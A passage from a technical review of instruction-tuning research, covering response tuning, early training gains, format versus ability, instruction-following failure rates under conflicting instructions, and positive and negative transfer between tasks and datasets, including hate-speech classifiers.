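The second factor, calculated from the published scores, hardly changed. When the untuned model produced a valid label, it was right about as often as the tuned model. This calculation is rough because the scores are averages over many tasks, and the untuned model may have produced valid labels mainly on the easier ones. With 200 examples per task, the tuned model reached 52%, about 9 points better than guessing.

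In this study, "low-resource" means few examples from each training task and no labels from the target task. A lightly tuned model may gain 30 points at classifying text and still do no better than chance. Publishing the chance score next to the model's score would make this clear.

Invalid answers can also reverse a comparison between models. T0 scored 34.0 on these classification tasks, which is worse than guessing, because only 65% of its answers were valid. Kung and Peng used constrained decoding, which allows the model to output only the listed labels. This raised T0's score to 51.3, ahead of a small Tk-Instruct model at 47.1 under the same constraint. T0's overall score rose from 32.3 to 40.7. Its poor result on Super-NaturalInstructions was therefore partly due to invalid answers, though Wang and colleagues had attributed it to the style of the prompts.

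### Tuning on answers alone or on one task

Hewitt and colleagues trained models on responses alone, a method called response tuning. They took LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with carefully chosen responses, and replaced every instruction with an empty string. Training minimises −log p(response | empty prompt). The training data contain no information about which response belongs to which instruction.

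They compared each model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a model tuned on the full LIMA data, using another language model as the judge. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. They also trained models on one narrow kind of task at a time.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
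| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from the names of dishes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning closed most of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether this was because the models still saw instructions in responses that begin by repeating the request. They estimated that slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses do this. After they removed most of the repetition, OLMo's win rate was 43.3%, almost exactly the same as before. The models must therefore learn the connection between requests and answers mostly in pretraining, which fits the earlier finding by Hewitt and colleagues that base models already rank the right response above a random one.

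Surprisingly, some models tuned on a single task could still respond normally to other kinds of requests. A model tuned only on poems could write an ordinary answer about how US states got their names. The mathematics model kept to the style of its training data on similar problems, but on most other requests the only trace of that style was a response ending with four hash signs and a number. The chess model failed, answering nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues think this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways.

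Llama-2-7B reached a win rate of 24.4% without any training when three handwritten rules adjusted its word probabilities. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise repeated words, and shift the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens. Removing any one of the rules cut the win rate to between 10% and 16%. Many of the answers were coherent but not very good. Even so, these crude changes brought a base model level with the best of the single-task models.

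These results seem to conflict with FLAN's ablation, where removing instructions eliminated the average gain, but the tests were quite different. FLAN was tested on whether it translated and answered factual questions correctly, while Hewitt and colleagues measured which of two open-ended answers a judge preferred. Unlike a response-tuned model, FLAN's input-only version had also learned to go straight from a bare input to an output, so it may well have treated an instruction as more input.

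### How early the gain appears

If tuning mainly changes the form of answers, it should work quickly. He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, saved copies of Llama-2-7B throughout instruction tuning and tested each on tasks outside the training data. On Super-NaturalInstructions, ROUGE and exact-match scores rose from about 15 to over 35 within 10 training steps, or 160 examples. The loss on unseen tasks reached its lowest point within 50 steps on all three collections they used.

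A hundred and sixty examples are too few to teach hundreds of tasks, so most of this early gain probably comes from abilities the base model already had. But the choice of examples also matters. He et al. took up to 20 examples from each of 1,600 training tasks and used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to measure how similar each example was to the test set. Then they trained a model on the same examples in different orders. Starting with the most similar examples quickly brought the test loss down to a low level. Starting with the least similar ones did worse than a random order.

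In a later experiment, two models started with the examples least similar to the test. One continued with dissimilar examples, while the other moved on to similar ones. Their losses were close until about step 950, when the second model reached the similar examples and its loss fell further. Sorting individual examples by similarity also worked better than sorting whole tasks, which suggests that an example from a differently named task can be closer to the test than most examples in a seemingly related task.

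He and colleagues conclude that zero-shot generalisation depends on similarity between individual training and test examples, and is not truly "zero-shot". Their evidence is suggestive but has some gaps. They split the tasks in this collection at random, so close relatives of a test task could easily end up in the training data, which FLAN's rule would have prevented. Two texts can also have similar embeddings because they share a format, a subject or a task, and the experiments don't separate these. They compared the orderings by loss, which falls when a model gets better at the task but also when it learns the expected form of an answer. They did only a small number of runs, all with one 7-billion-parameter model.

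### Whether the gain is only format

Kung and Peng argue that much of the gain from instruction tuning may come from superficial patterns such as the output format. One objection is that their classification tests were easy to guess. If picking a label at random gets 43%, a model can look competent without using the task definition, and a good definition can raise the score less.

The free-text tasks provide the best evidence against the claim that guessing explains everything, because a model can't score well on them by picking from a list, yet removing the definitions still made little difference. But the prompts in that experiment still contained two solved examples, which are often enough to show what the task is. In the experiment with wrong examples, the prompts still contained the definition. Suppose that either a definition or a pair of examples is enough to raise a score from 20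 to 45, and that having both adds nothing. Removing either one alone would then leave the score at 45, even though the model depends on having one of them. Small losses in two separate experiments are therefore weak evidence that a model uses neither.

The prompts in FLAN's ablation had no solved examples, and the instructions made a large difference. Kung and Peng also mention a concurrent study of the same data by Fan Yin and colleagues, who cut most of each definition but kept the statement of what the user wants. Performance stayed the same or improved. So when removing instruction text has little effect, the reason may sometimes be that the removed text was unnecessary.

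The scores above chance may be evidence that tuning teaches more than format. LLaMA-7B is the clearest case. It got 4.4% of the classification answers right before tuning and 59.2% after tuning with full definitions. Perfect formatting with random labels would have scored about 43%, more than 16 points lower. But 14 of those points remained when the model had only a list of labels and one example, so the full definition added less than 3. The 14 points could come from skills learned on the training tasks, from the example, or from abilities that LLaMA already had but couldn't show until it produced valid labels.

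Testing an untuned model with constrained decoding would help to separate these, because it would show how accurate the base model is once format is no longer a problem. Kung and Peng applied the constraint only to tuned models. On their evidence, format explains nearly all of the classification gain for a small T5 with very little tuning data, but less of it for larger models or with more data. The free-text results are inconclusive.

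These altered-instruction and early-training results all come from tuning models that have at most 7 billion parameters and were released before 2025. FLAN was much larger but dates from 2021. Kung and Peng warn that larger models may behave differently.

### Telling a model to do the opposite

A more direct test keeps the format fixed and changes only what the instruction asks for. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) applied this test to five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model got the same questions with a normal instruction and with a conflicting one. The normal instruction asked for the right option in a multiple-choice question, the sentiment of a text, or the answer to an arithmetic problem. The conflicting instruction asked for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment, or twice the correct answer. The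 experiment used three datasets for each kind of task and three wordings of each instruction.

Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate. It takes only the questions that a model got right under the normal instruction, and gives the share on which the model still produced that answer after being told not to:

```
failure rate = P(original answer under the conflicting instruction
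                 | right answer under the normal instruction)
```

A model that can't do the task therefore isn't counted as failing to follow instructions. For multiple choice and sentiment, Farajidizaji and Raina compared the probabilities of the allowed answers, so every response was valid and format couldn't affect the result. The table shows normal accuracy followed by the failure rate for one dataset of each kind. Both are percentages averaged over the three wordings.

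| Model size | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | MAWPS (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 65.0 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 93.6 | 27.0 / 60.8 |
| 2B | 80.3 / 92.1 | 84.6 / 84.1 | 39.8 / 24.2 |
| 4B | 91.7 / 36.1 | 89.1 / 36.8 | 71.3 / 25.2 |
| 9B | 94.5 / 20.1 | 90.4 / 49.9 | 80.7 / 4.2 |
| 27B | 97.5 / 0.5 | 92.0 / 8.6 | 93.6 / 5.6 |

The smallest model classified 82.5% of the film reviews correctly. When told to give the opposite label, it still gave the true label for 93.6% of the reviews it had got right. An ordinary benchmark would have measured only its accuracy under the normal instruction. The 27-billion-parameter model did better on the normal tasks and also usually followed the conflicting instruction. Answer format can't explain the failures, since the allowed answers were the same under both instructions. Guessing can't explain them either, since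 choosing at random among four options would give a failure rate of about 25%.

Improvement with model size was uneven. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it must have followed one wording almost every time and mostly failed to follow the other two. A mid-sized model's apparent ability to follow an instruction can therefore depend on the instruction's wording.

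On the arithmetic datasets, a low failure rate can reflect bad arithmetic, because a model that gives neither the original answer nor its double isn't counted as failing. This may be why the 2-billion-parameter model has such a low failure rate on MAWPS. On MultiArith, another arithmetic dataset, the smallest model solved only about 16 of 180 problems under the normal instruction, too few for a reliable rate. The largest model solved 97% of the MultiArith problems, but its failure rate was 17.7%, compared with 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

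Even large instruction-tuned models can fail to follow unusual instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, contains 1,012 requests that go against the habits models usually learn from tuning data. These include requests for wrong answers, text with deliberate errors, and code without comments. On the English half, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 at its high reasoning setting and GPT-5 scored 73.7, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 40.3. On requests for deliberately wrong answers, that Qwen3 model scored 21.9, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 58.4. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The Qwen3.5 tests had such reasoning switched off, so the success of the 27-billion-parameter model doesn't depend on it.

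Neither study compares these models with their base versions, and recent models usually go through reinforcement learning after instruction tuning. The results show that some current models can use an instruction to override a familiar task, but instruction tuning may be only part of the reason.

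## Transfer from one task type to another

Experiments that withhold a task type can't show which of the remaining tasks improved the model's performance on it, or whether some reduced it. To find out, researchers train a model on one source task, or on a small selection, and measure how its score changes on a different target task. If the score falls, they call it negative transfer.

### One training task against hundreds

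Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, compared the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 with models each trained on a single task. They trained one "expert" for each of 296 prompts from 36 datasets, nearly all of which were in T0's training mix. Each expert was the 3-billion-parameter T5 with its weights frozen and a small trainable module added. They tested every expert zero-shot on the 11 datasets that the T0 project had withheld.

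Seven of the 296 experts had a higher mean accuracy than T0-3B on the 11 test datasets. The best, trained only on Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, scored 54.6 against T0-3B's 51.4. But Jang and colleagues picked it from the 296 using those same test scores, so some of its lead is due to luck. They also ran it on 13 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tests that had played no part in the choice. It scored 48.1 there against T0-3B's 46.8, but T0-3B did better on seven of the 13 tasks.

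The results also depend on how one chooses the expert. The most practical method stores 100 training examples for each expert. For a new dataset, it takes 32 inputs without their labels and uses embeddings to find the stored example closest to each. It then picks the expert whose examples come up most often.

| Model | How the expert is chosen | 11 classification datasets | 8 text-generation datasets |
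|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B | No choice to make | 51.4 | 38.0 |
| One expert for all datasets | Highest mean score on the test datasets | 54.6 | 44.8 |
| One expert per dataset | Similarity to 32 unlabelled inputs | 53.5 | 32.6 |
| One expert per dataset | Highest score on that test dataset | 63.4 | 51.7 |

The last row is an upper bound, since those choices require the test labels. The retrieval method needs no labels and beat T0-3B by two points on classification, but it scored more than five points lower on text generation. The expert that did best on text generation was trained to summarise dialogues. It scored about nine points below T0-3B on the classification datasets, so no single expert was a good general replacement.

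The Cosmos QA expert's average lead over T0-3B comes from three sentence-completion datasets, on each of which it gained 12 to 17 points. On the other eight datasets, it averaged about one point below T0-3B. T0 was already known to be weak at sentence completion, and its developers had found that it did better on HellaSwag without an instruction. The expert's training prompt, named "no prompt text", apparently contained no instruction either. The experiment shows that training on a broad mix can lose the benefit of a useful source, at least for a small model, but it's weak evidence that training on one task is generally better than training on hundreds.

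*Not All Tasks Are Born Equal* (2023) picks key training tasks by how the training tasks transfer to one another, without looking at the test tasks. This avoids the problem of choosing tasks by their test scores. Training on a small number of key tasks, mostly question answering, worked better than training on the full set, and removing them from the full set hurt performance substantially.

### Which properties of the data carry over

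The obvious way to choose a source task is to pick one that resembles the target. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, tested this with the base version of Llama 3.2 3B. They used LoRA to train nine copies, each on 10,000 examples from one dataset, and tested every copy on the other tasks. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers. Goat contains arithmetic problems with large numbers, Flipkart contains shop reviews, and IMDB contains film reviews.

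| Trained on | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Goat | Code | Flipkart | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.78 | 6.36 | 21.55 | 63.55 | 51.45 |
| School mathematics | 44.96 | 5.40 | 20.50 | 46.10 | 49.65 |
| Goat | 13.42 | 24.65 | 21.65 | 57.85 | 53.00 |
| Code | 19.18 | 8.45 | 29.38 | 70.90 | 51.15 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 9.33 | 6.00 | 20.55 | 5.85 | 53.50 |
| Flipkart | 14.59 | 5.96 | 21.84 | 92.65 | 77.15 |
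| IMDB | 12.78 | 6.96 | 22.19 | 85.55 | 91.45 |

Training on code raised the GSM8K score by 9.4 points, while training on mathematics lowered the code score by about one point. Code also helped with GSM8K much more than Goat did, even though Goat is a mathematics dataset. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to answer length. Goat's answers are short, GSM8K needs several written steps, and a fine-tuned model partly keeps the typical answer length of its training data on new tasks.

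Models also carry over how often they give each label. About 81% of the Flipkart reviews are positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would score about 81. Training on IMDB raised the Flipkart score by 22 points, but only to 85.55, so most of that gain could come from answering "positive" more often. Training on MNLI lowered the Flipkart score to 5.85, close to the 4.9% of Flipkart reviews that are neutral. "Neutral" is one of MNLI's three labels, and the model may have kept using it. When Krishna and colleagues rebuilt the Flipkart training set so that half of its reviews were negative, the trained model's IMDB score dropped from 77.15 to 57.80.

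Some of the paper's other evidence is less convincing. A model trained on Amazon reviews with deliberately wrong labels did about as well on other tasks as one trained with correct labels (4.02 against 3.34 on GSM8K). But both scores are well below the untuned model's 9.78, so correct labels gave no benefit that wrong labels could have removed. The paper also suggests that balancing the Flipkart data helps with detecting toxic comments. But it lists the unbalanced model's score on that task as 39.10 in one table and 49.10 in another, and guessing would score 50.

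Neither similarity of style nor similarity of meaning predicted the effects on GSM8K. MNLI's text was very similar to the mathematics data and gave no gain, while the dissimilar Flipkart reviews added almost five points. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, reached a similar conclusion on a much larger scale. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, using ten datasets, and found that the best predictor of improvement was the training text's perplexity under the base model. For a text of N tokens,

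```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )
```

Training data with low perplexity, which the base model already found easy to predict, tended to bring larger gains. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. The result fits the evidence that tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, but it is only a correlation, and easily predicted text may also differ from other text in style and quality.

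Harada and colleagues also found that training on 1,000 FLAN examples lowered most benchmark scores, but not the score on a question-answering test close to FLAN's content. Their benchmarks included programming and open-ended conversation, for which FLAN's brief answers are probably poor training data.

### Transfer in two directions

Any measure of similarity gives the same value from A to B as from B to A, so it can't fully describe transfer if transfer depends on direction. In *TASKWEB*, Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023) ran about 25,000 transfers between 22 tasks, with models of up to 770 million parameters. They trained each model on a source task and then on 1,000 examples of the target, so their scores aren't zero-shot. The effect of transfer had the same sign in both directions in only 97 of 210 pairs (46%), which is no better than chance, so whether A helped B didn't predict whether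 B would help A.

In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) studied nine more recent instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on a single benchmark in one of 11 languages, using only 200 to 300 examples, and tested it on the other benchmarks and languages. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, on other benchmarks in the same language. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Global-MMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU.

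| Tested on | Trained on Global-MMLU | Trained on HellaSwag | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | – | +2.55 | +3.09 | +2.71 |
| HellaSwag | +0.09 | – | +0.24 | +1.24 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.14 | +0.36 | – | −0.43 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.01 | – |

The mean gain is 0.81 points, but it falls to about 0.15 without Global-MMLU as a target. Transfer from every other benchmark raised the score on Global-MMLU, while transfer from Global-MMLU to the others produced almost no gain. In 11.4% of cases, the target's score fell by at least one point, or four questions in a test of 400. Transfer between languages within the same task was safer, with a mean gain of 1.25 points and a drop of at least one point in 7.1% of cases.

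Dymkiewicz and colleagues then attributed 48.6% of the variation in these cross-task effects to the target, 8.7% to the model and only 2.0% to the source. The 2.0% covers only how much a source helps or hurts all targets alike. If a source helps one target and hurts another, that effect falls into the unexplained remainder, which was 40.8%. Their result therefore rules out a source that is best for every target, but there may still be a good source for a particular target.

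The benchmarks in this study differ in subject as well as task. The models were also trained on whole questions and answers for TruthfulQA, but only on the letter of the right option for the other three. Dymkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why TruthfulQA was the strongest source of transfer.

### Eight task types from one corpus

*A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) separates the type of task from the subject matter by building every type of task from the same 110 papers on motor control and its disorders. The study used the 88 oldest papers for training and the 22 newest for testing. GPT-5-mini turned passages into eight types of task: definitions, fill-in-the-blank items, multiple choice with one right answer, multiple choice with several, term matching, causal explanations, multi-hop questions (which require two pieces of evidence) and critiques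 of a study's methods.

Each training run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the source types in the mixture, with none of the target type. The 751 runs covered five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. All six models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures domain instruction tuning, and a base model might respond differently.

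Siboni and Rostami describe the results with an additive model:

```
y_T(M) = μ_T + Σ β_(S→T) · z_S + ε
```

Here y_T(M) is the accuracy on the target type T after training on M, the set of source types in the mixture. The sum runs over every type except the target, and z_S is 1 if the mixture contains source S and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β_(S→T) is the number of points that S adds to the target's accuracy, or takes away if it is negative. μ_T is a constant for the target, and ε is the part of the accuracy that the model does not explain. For a target such as multi-hop questions, the coefficients come from 53 different mixtures.

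The model is deliberately crude. It treats a source the same way whether that source fills all 6,000 places or a sixth of them, and it ignores interactions between sources. For Qwen3-32B, it still explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on mixtures left out of the fit, after differences between targets were removed. Adding an interaction for every pair of sources raised this to 84%.

The table gives the coefficients for multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B in both directions. Each coefficient is the change in accuracy when the source replaces an average one.

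| Other task type | Its effect on multi-hop questions | Effect of multi-hop questions on it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| Causal explanations | +2.55 | +10.71 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | +1.27 | +0.50 |
| Term matching | +0.75 | +0.07 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.03 | +0.29 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.09 | +0.69 |
| Critiques | −9.72 | −3.85 |

Training on definitions raises multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points compared with training on an average source, while training on multi-hop questions lowers definition accuracy. Siboni and Rostami report the second effect as −1.9 points, but they measure the change from adding multi-hop questions to a mixture. Adding definitions to a mixture raises multi-hop accuracy by about 5.1 points, so the effects still go in opposite directions when measured the same way.

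Of the 28 pairs of task types, transfer reliably differed between the two directions in 14 pairs on Qwen3-32B and 13 on Mistral. It clearly helped in one direction and hurt in the other in only three pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral. The largest asymmetry was between two types that helped each other. Training on multi-hop questions added 10.7 points on causal explanations, while training on causal explanations added 2.6 points on multi-hop questions.

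### Dropping the harmful sources

Siboni and Rostami choose a mixture for a target by keeping every source that should raise the target's accuracy and dropping the rest. For multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B, they keep definitions, causal explanations, fill-in-the-blank items and term matching, and drop critiques and both kinds of multiple choice. The coefficients for multiple choice are close to zero, so nearly all of the expected improvement comes from removing the critiques.

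Before training on any of the chosen mixtures, they recorded a prediction of how each would compare with a mixture of all seven sources. For multi-hop questions they predicted a gain of 9.9 points. The untuned model scored 20%, training on all seven sources raised this to only 22%, and training on the four chosen sources raised it to 34%, a gain of 11.9 points over the seven-source mixture, averaged over three runs. Accuracy on critiques rose from 8% to 16% with a different selection of sources. Over eight such tests the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. The two failures were on causal explanations, where the model predicted small gains but accuracy fell by about a point, which is within the noise.

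The total stayed at 6,000 examples, so each of the four remaining sources had 1,500 instead of about 860. Part of the gain could come from these extra examples. Siboni and Rostami didn't test this by holding the number of examples per source constant, but they have some evidence against it as the main explanation. A rival method that chose the three sources most similar to the target had 2,000 examples of each and still scored 3.4 points lower. With five sources, its selection included the critiques, and it scored 12.9 points lower. These comparisons use one run per mixture.

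Training on just the best source did slightly better than the four-source mixture on multi-hop questions, but this was one run, and a check flagged it for malformed output. The result resembles that of the Cosmos QA expert, and the narrower training had a similar drawback. On average over the tests, the single-source models did worse on the other tasks. Even the chosen mixtures scored 2.4 points lower on the other tasks than training on everything.

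The coefficients carried over fairly well to other models. Those from Qwen3-32B correlated at 0.88 with Mistral's, and mixtures chosen with Qwen3-32B beat the seven-source mixture in 11 of 12 tests on smaller models. Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is a property of the data. But Harada and colleagues found that the relationships between training datasets varied considerably from model to model, and in tests by Dymkiewicz and colleagues there was little consistency across models in which target gained most from a given source. However, the effects in the Dymkiewicz study were often a fraction of a point, so random variation could easily have changed their order.

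### How far to trust the scores

A program graded the definitions, explanations, multi-hop answers and critiques, with no human review. It counted an answer as correct if the similarity between its embedding and that of a reference answer was above 0.85. GPT-5-mini wrote both the references and the training data, so a model can gain points by learning to write like GPT-5-mini. The untuned Qwen3-32B's 20% on multi-hop questions probably reflects this grading rule as much as the model's ability to answer them.

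The rule also favors answers with more than one sentence, which get two chances to pass instead of one. The choice of training sources sometimes completely changed whether a model gave such answers. On critiques, 94% of the answers from the Mistral model trained on all seven sources had more than one sentence, compared with 0.2% after training on the chosen sources. When Siboni and Rostami counted only one-sentence answers, Mistral's 8.6-point gain disappeared, though this left fewer than 6% of the answers from one of the two runs. Qwen3-32B's multi-hop gain remained in the same check, at 11.4 points. It is therefore better evidence of a real effect, although the concern about matching GPT-5-mini's style still applies.

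The results were weak on a second corpus, 951 abstracts about cancer immunotherapy. No pair of task types had clearly opposite effects in the two directions. The coefficients correlated at only 0.55 and 0.28 with those of the two models trained on the first corpus. In a retrospective test, mixtures chosen with the additive model did half a point worse than the widest mixtures available. The second corpus had about a tenth as many test items and much less training data, so it's hard to say whether the method failed or the measurements were too noisy.

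### The number of tasks and the average task

Siboni and Rostami also prove a result about the claim that training on more tasks helps. Suppose that accuracy depends on which sources are in the mixture and also on d, the number of sources. The additive model then needs another term, γ·d, where γ is the benefit of each extra task regardless of what it is. But every source in the mixture adds exactly 1 to the count, so d = Σ z_S. For any number c,

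```
Σ (β_S + c) · z_S + (γ − c) · d  =  Σ β_S · z_S + c·d + γ·d − c·d
                                 =  Σ β_S · z_S + γ·d
```

Adding c to the effect of every source and subtracting it from the benefit of size therefore leaves the predictions unchanged. Suppose that accuracy starts at 20% and rises by 2 points with each of three tasks. Each task may contribute 2 points regardless of how many there are, or the tasks themselves may contribute nothing while each increase in their number adds 2 points. No amount of data on which tasks were present can distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same accuracy for every set of tasks.

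The second part of the lemma is that when researchers plot accuracy against the number of tasks, the slope of the best-fit line is a weighted average of the individual source effects. This is a simple average if every source appears equally often at every mixture size. In the experiments, the slopes and the average effects correlated at 0.90. On Qwen3-32B, accuracy on causal explanations rose by 2.9 points per added source, while accuracy on definitions fell by 0.8 points.

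This changes how to read earlier results, such as Wei and colleagues' gains from adding task clusters to FLAN. A rising curve shows that the added tasks helped on average, but not that each one helped or that leaving some out wouldn't have been better. The curves are still useful in practice, because adding another task is a reasonable bet when the average task helps and nobody knows which ones do harm. In these experiments, though, each new source also reduced the number of examples from the others, which needn't happen when a developer can use a larger dataset.

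A purely additive model can explain only a straight line, not the logarithmic curve that Wang and colleagues found. The lemma extends to interactions between sources, which can produce a curve. For example, if later tasks mostly repeat what earlier ones taught, each will add less than the one before. The curve could then flatten because those particular tasks overlap, rather than because of a general law about the number of tasks.

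The same ambiguity affects attempts to find the best number of tasks. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, trained on 51 mixtures of five tasks and tested on the same five. Training on one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and training on three worked best with larger ones. Programming helped with mathematics but interfered with creative writing. Siboni and Rostami point out that the shift from one or two tasks to three could equally mean that the average effect of a task changes with the amount of data. The best number might well differ with another set of five tasks.

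## Training on one dataset and testing on another of the same task

Two datasets for the same task can differ in their texts, their annotators and the meaning of their labels. For example, one hate-speech dataset may contain tweets and another comments from a news site, and their annotators may have used different definitions of hate. If a model has learned the task itself, much of what it gained on one dataset should carry over to the other. Researchers can measure this by training a model on one dataset and comparing its scores on the other before and after training.

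### Classification and writing

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, ran this experiment with Llama-2-7B (2023) on three classification tasks and two writing tasks. For each task, they trained on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples from one dataset, far more than few-shot fine-tuning uses. The table covers the test datasets they considered clearly different from the training data.

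| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Result compared with untuned Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | XSum | PeerRead, CNN/DailyMail | Worse |
| Writing a question for a given answer | SocialQA | TweetQA, SciQ | Worse |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | SST-2, Yelp | About the same |
| Paraphrase | PAWS | QQP, STS-B | Better |
| Entailment | MNLI | RTE, GPTNLI | Better |

On new examples from the training dataset, the tuned models usually beat untuned Llama-2, even when the untuned model had solved examples in its prompt. Accuracy on PAWS was 81.6% after training on 2,000 examples and 93.2% after 4,000. Going from 4,000 to 6,000 made little difference and sometimes lowered the score. Sentiment was the exception, probably because Llama-2 was already good at it.

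Yang and colleagues suggest that classification transfers better because the set of possible answers stays the same. The writing datasets also differ in what counts as a good answer. XSum's reference summaries are one sentence long, CNN/DailyMail's are several sentences long, and the example from PeerRead is the title of a scientific paper. A model that has learned to write one-sentence news summaries will get a low ROUGE-L score on CNN/DailyMail and PeerRead, even if its summaries are accurate.

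Even with solved examples in the prompt to show the required length and style, the tuned models did worse than untuned Llama-2 with the same number of examples. Training had apparently made them less responsive to the prompt. When the researchers put one or two solved examples in each training prompt, the models did better on new writing datasets, and one overtook untuned Llama-2 on PeerRead. This method also changed the weights less, but it didn't help with classification. The learning rate of 0.002 was 20 times the rate Edman and colleagues used for hate speech, and it may have made the models lose more general ability than necessary.

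Models trained on classification scored almost zero on the writing tasks because they mostly answered with labels. This was partly because all the prompts began with the same symbols. With differently worded prompts, the model trained on Amazon reviews began to produce summaries, but it still couldn't write questions. Training on a writing task generally didn't hurt classification, and training on XSum clearly improved accuracy on MNLI.

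### Hate speech with one dataset left out

Training on many datasets should make a model less dependent on any one dataset's peculiarities. Edman and colleagues trained a model called HIPPO on 36 English hate-speech datasets, which together contain about 650,000 training examples after removing duplicates. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets, ranging from deciding whether a tweet is hateful to rewriting a toxic comment politely. For each of the nine, they also trained a version without that dataset's training examples. Every version started from the same instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters.

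They mark six of the tasks as having no equivalent, or only a partial one, in the remaining training data. The table separates these six from the other 11 and gives averages for each group, calculated from the published scores.

| Tasks | Zero-shot, before tuning | Tuned, target dataset left out | Tuned, target dataset included | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 | 30% |
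| 11 with an equivalent in other datasets | 56.0 | 63.7 | 70.2 | 54% |
| 6 with no equivalent, or only a partial one | 40.0 | 43.2 | 70.3 | 10% |

Tuning raised the average by 19.9 points when the training data included the target dataset and by 6.0 points when it did not. The 6.0-point average combines new datasets with new kinds of task. On the 11 tasks that also appear in other datasets, a little over half of the gain remained when the target dataset was left out. Almost none remained on the other six, which include sorting sexist remarks into fine-grained categories.

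Models trained only on the target dataset averaged 68.0, 2.3 points below the model trained on all 36 datasets. The target's own labels thus account for most of the improvement, and the other 35 datasets add little once those labels are available. When the target was left out of training, the 4-billion-parameter model did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which averaged 55.3 zero-shot.

The untuned model might have done better with other prompts. Edman and colleagues gave it the instructions they used in training, which didn't define the labels, and they acknowledge that they didn't optimise these instructions. A higher zero-shot score would reduce both gains by the same number of points, and so lower the share of the gain that carries over to the other dataset.

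The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did badly even though its training included the target datasets, largely because many of its answers were invalid, so its failure isn't evidence about transfer. On one task, detecting hateful or offensive posts, it scored 22.2, compared with 71.5 for the 4-billion-parameter model before any tuning. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 71.7 with the target datasets included in training. Only the 4-billion-parameter model was trained with datasets left out, so it's unclear whether larger models keep more of their gain.

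Tuning on English also carried over poorly to the same tasks in other languages. The fully tuned model classified non-English texts worse overall than the untuned one. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset stayed competitive with the untuned model, which suggests that long training on English texts caused some of the decline.

### Label frequencies and label definitions

Six of the 17 tasks got worse when the model trained on the other datasets.

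| Task | Zero-shot | Target left out | Target included |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASOC19-C: is the post targeted? | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| OffensEval20-B: is the post targeted? | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| HatEval19-B: is the post targeted? (averaged with a second task) | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| HatEval19-A: is the post hateful? | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| ParaDetox: rewrite the text politely | 48.0 | 46.4 | 64.8 |
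| HASOC19-A: is the post hateful or offensive? | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 |

Three of them involve deciding whether abuse has a target. Edman and colleagues point out that the datasets differ greatly in how common each answer is. In HatEval19's training data, 51% of the texts are targeted, compared with 85% in HASOC19 and 88% in OffensEval20. As in the review experiments by Krishna and colleagues, a model can carry such frequencies over to a new dataset and may answer unclear cases based on them.

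Suppose that a model has learned from data in which 88% of texts are targeted, and that it gives a particular tweet an 80% probability of being targeted. Its odds are 4 to 1. If only 51% of texts are targeted in the new dataset, and the two classes otherwise look the same as before, the odds should be

```
new odds = 4 × (0.51 / 0.49) / (0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 0.57
```

That is a probability of about 36%, so the right answer changes from "targeted" to "untargeted" although the tweet is the same.

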